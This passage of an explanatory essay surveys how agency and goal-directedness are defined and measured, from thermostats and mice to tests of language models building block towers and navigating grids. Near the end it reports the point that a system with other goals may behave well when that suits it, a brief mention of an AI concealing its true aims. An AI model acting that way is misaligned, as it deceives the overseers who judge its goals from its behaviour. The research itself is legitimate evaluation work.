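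A milder change shows that Kenton's test requires a system to adapt its rule, not just its action. Suppose the heater loses half its strength on a night when it is 0 degrees outside. The thermostat with a gain of 50 now calls for almost twice as much output, and the room settles at 19.23 degrees instead of 19.61. Its action has adapted to the weaker heater, but its rule is still to call for 50 units of output per degree of error. To pass the test, it would have to raise its gain.

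The mouse, by contrast, is an agent by Kenton's definition but controls nothing within a trial, because it makes one choice per trial and can't correct it. Once it has learned to go right, an experimenter can put the cheese on the left for a single trial, and the mouse will go right and miss it.

People can often do both. In Marken and Powers's tracking experiment, the person regained control of the cursor after the computer reversed the effect of the handle. That reversal is the same kind of change as turning a heater into a cooler. James's wall is also closer to this kind of change than to a disturbance, because it alters what walking straight ahead will achieve. But getting round a wall doesn't require a new rule, since a robot using Bug2 does it with a program that never changes.

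A thermostat could also have a second circuit that reverses the first when the heating makes the error worse, like the second level that Marken and Powers added to their simulation. It is debatable whether that thermostat adapts its rule, because the first circuit's rule changes but the two circuits together follow a larger rule that stays the same.

### Does agency depend on a frame of reference?

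*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) objects that the procedure in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton and colleagues) can give different answers for essentially the same system, depending on how the modeller represents it. A mouse seeking cheese can be modelled with separate mechanisms, or with the cheese's location as an ordinary variable that the mouse responds to. The procedure finds an agent in the first model but not in the second, and the definition doesn't settle what makes something a mechanism. *Discovering Agents* had already noted that the labels depend on which variables the modeller includes. If a model leaves out a decision but includes its immediate effects, the procedure will label those effects as decisions.

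Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether something is an agent depends on the frame of reference used to judge it. They define an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts its actions in pursuit of that goal. Each of these properties, they argue, depends on an arbitrary prior choice. When a person holds a stick, for example, an observer could draw the boundary to include the stick or leave it out. Goals are even less constrained. Someone could say that a broken thermostat stuck on 20 degrees has the goal of setting the temperature to 20, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. They call their argument philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work.

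The thermostat supports Abel and colleagues' claim that agency depends on a frame of reference, since it fails Kenton's test when considered alone but passes when considered together with its designers. But "arbitrary" seems too strong a word. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but once an observer has chosen the frame, the speed is fixed. Similarly, once someone has drawn a boundary around the thermostat and said what would count as a new rule, rewiring the heater gives a definite answer. Some frames are also more useful than others. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive power might be a way to choose between frames. By that standard, the rock's supposed goal is worthless because it would fit anything the rock might do.

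### Measuring goal-directedness by degree

MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no answer with a score, which measures how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming it has a certain goal than by guessing at random. Because a system may pursue a goal badly, they consider every level of success it could have and the most random behaviour that would achieve each level. The score is based on whichever of these behaviours best predicts the system's choices.

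In their main example, a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or its right, with equal chances of each, and goes towards it 80% of the time. Its score for the goal of getting cheese is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because the measure doesn't distinguish between seeking an outcome and avoiding it. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. Any system also scores 0 for an outcome it can't affect.

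The score applies only to the circumstances in which it was measured. A mouse that turns right whatever it sees scores 0.69 for pursuing cheese if the cheese is always on the right, but 0 if an experimenter puts the cheese on the left in half the trials. MacDermott and colleagues recognise this weakness and suggest that interventions might separate true goals, which still predict behaviour when circumstances change, from spurious ones, but they leave that extension to future work.

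The score also depends on which outcomes the observer considers. Any system with fixed responses gets the highest possible score for the goal of producing its own actions, so the mouse that always turns right counts as perfectly goal-directed towards turning right. The observer can avoid this by considering only outcomes outside the system. But if the observer leaves out the outcome the system is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low, just as a tester can miss a controlled variable by never thinking of it.

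### Tests on language models

Most of these definitions come with small made-up examples. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested trained systems, and they define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal:

GD = (actual result − random result)/(result with full use of abilities − random result)

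The models had to build towers from simulated blocks by giving commands. A model scores 0.75 if it builds a tower 16.5 centimetres high when random choices would produce one of 15 centimetres and using its full abilities would produce one of 17. Everitt and colleagues estimated the height a model could reach with its full abilities from how well it did each part of the task separately.

One task added disturbances by giving each command a 20% chance of turning into a random one and sometimes inserting an irrelevant Wikipedia passage into the replies. In another, the tower fell when it reached a certain height, and the experimenters watched whether the model would start again. They tested eight models in the spring of 2025, and newer models have since overtaken all of them. Most of the eight didn't fully use their abilities. They often took too few measurements of the blocks when measuring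 was the first step of a larger task, but took more when it was the whole task.

Unlike James's obstacle test, this definition separates pursuing a goal from being good at reaching it. The robot that halted in front of the wall could score 1, because it fully used the only method it had.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, try to reach a goal square in a grid with walls. They reflected and rotated the grids, and swapped the start with the goal, and found no significant difference in the model's performance. That rules out a simple preference such as moving upwards. The test is fairly easy to pass, though, because iron filings drawn to a magnet would also behave the same way in a mirror-image arrangement. Arghal and colleagues also found a rough map of the grid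 in the model's internal activity, including the positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. They consider internal evidence necessary because a system that fails may have the goal but lack the ability to reach it, and a system with other goals may behave well when that is useful to it.

Their most informative change was to include a key without a locked door. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model fetched the key every time. Without the door, it picked up the key in only 17% of runs, as one would expect if it had mostly fetched the key to open the door. This change is close to what Kenton and colleagues recommend, because it removes the effect that made fetching the key worthwhile. The key still had some influence, however. Three quarters of the model's mistaken moves in the grids without a door were towards the key,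 and when two routes to the goal were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67% of the time.
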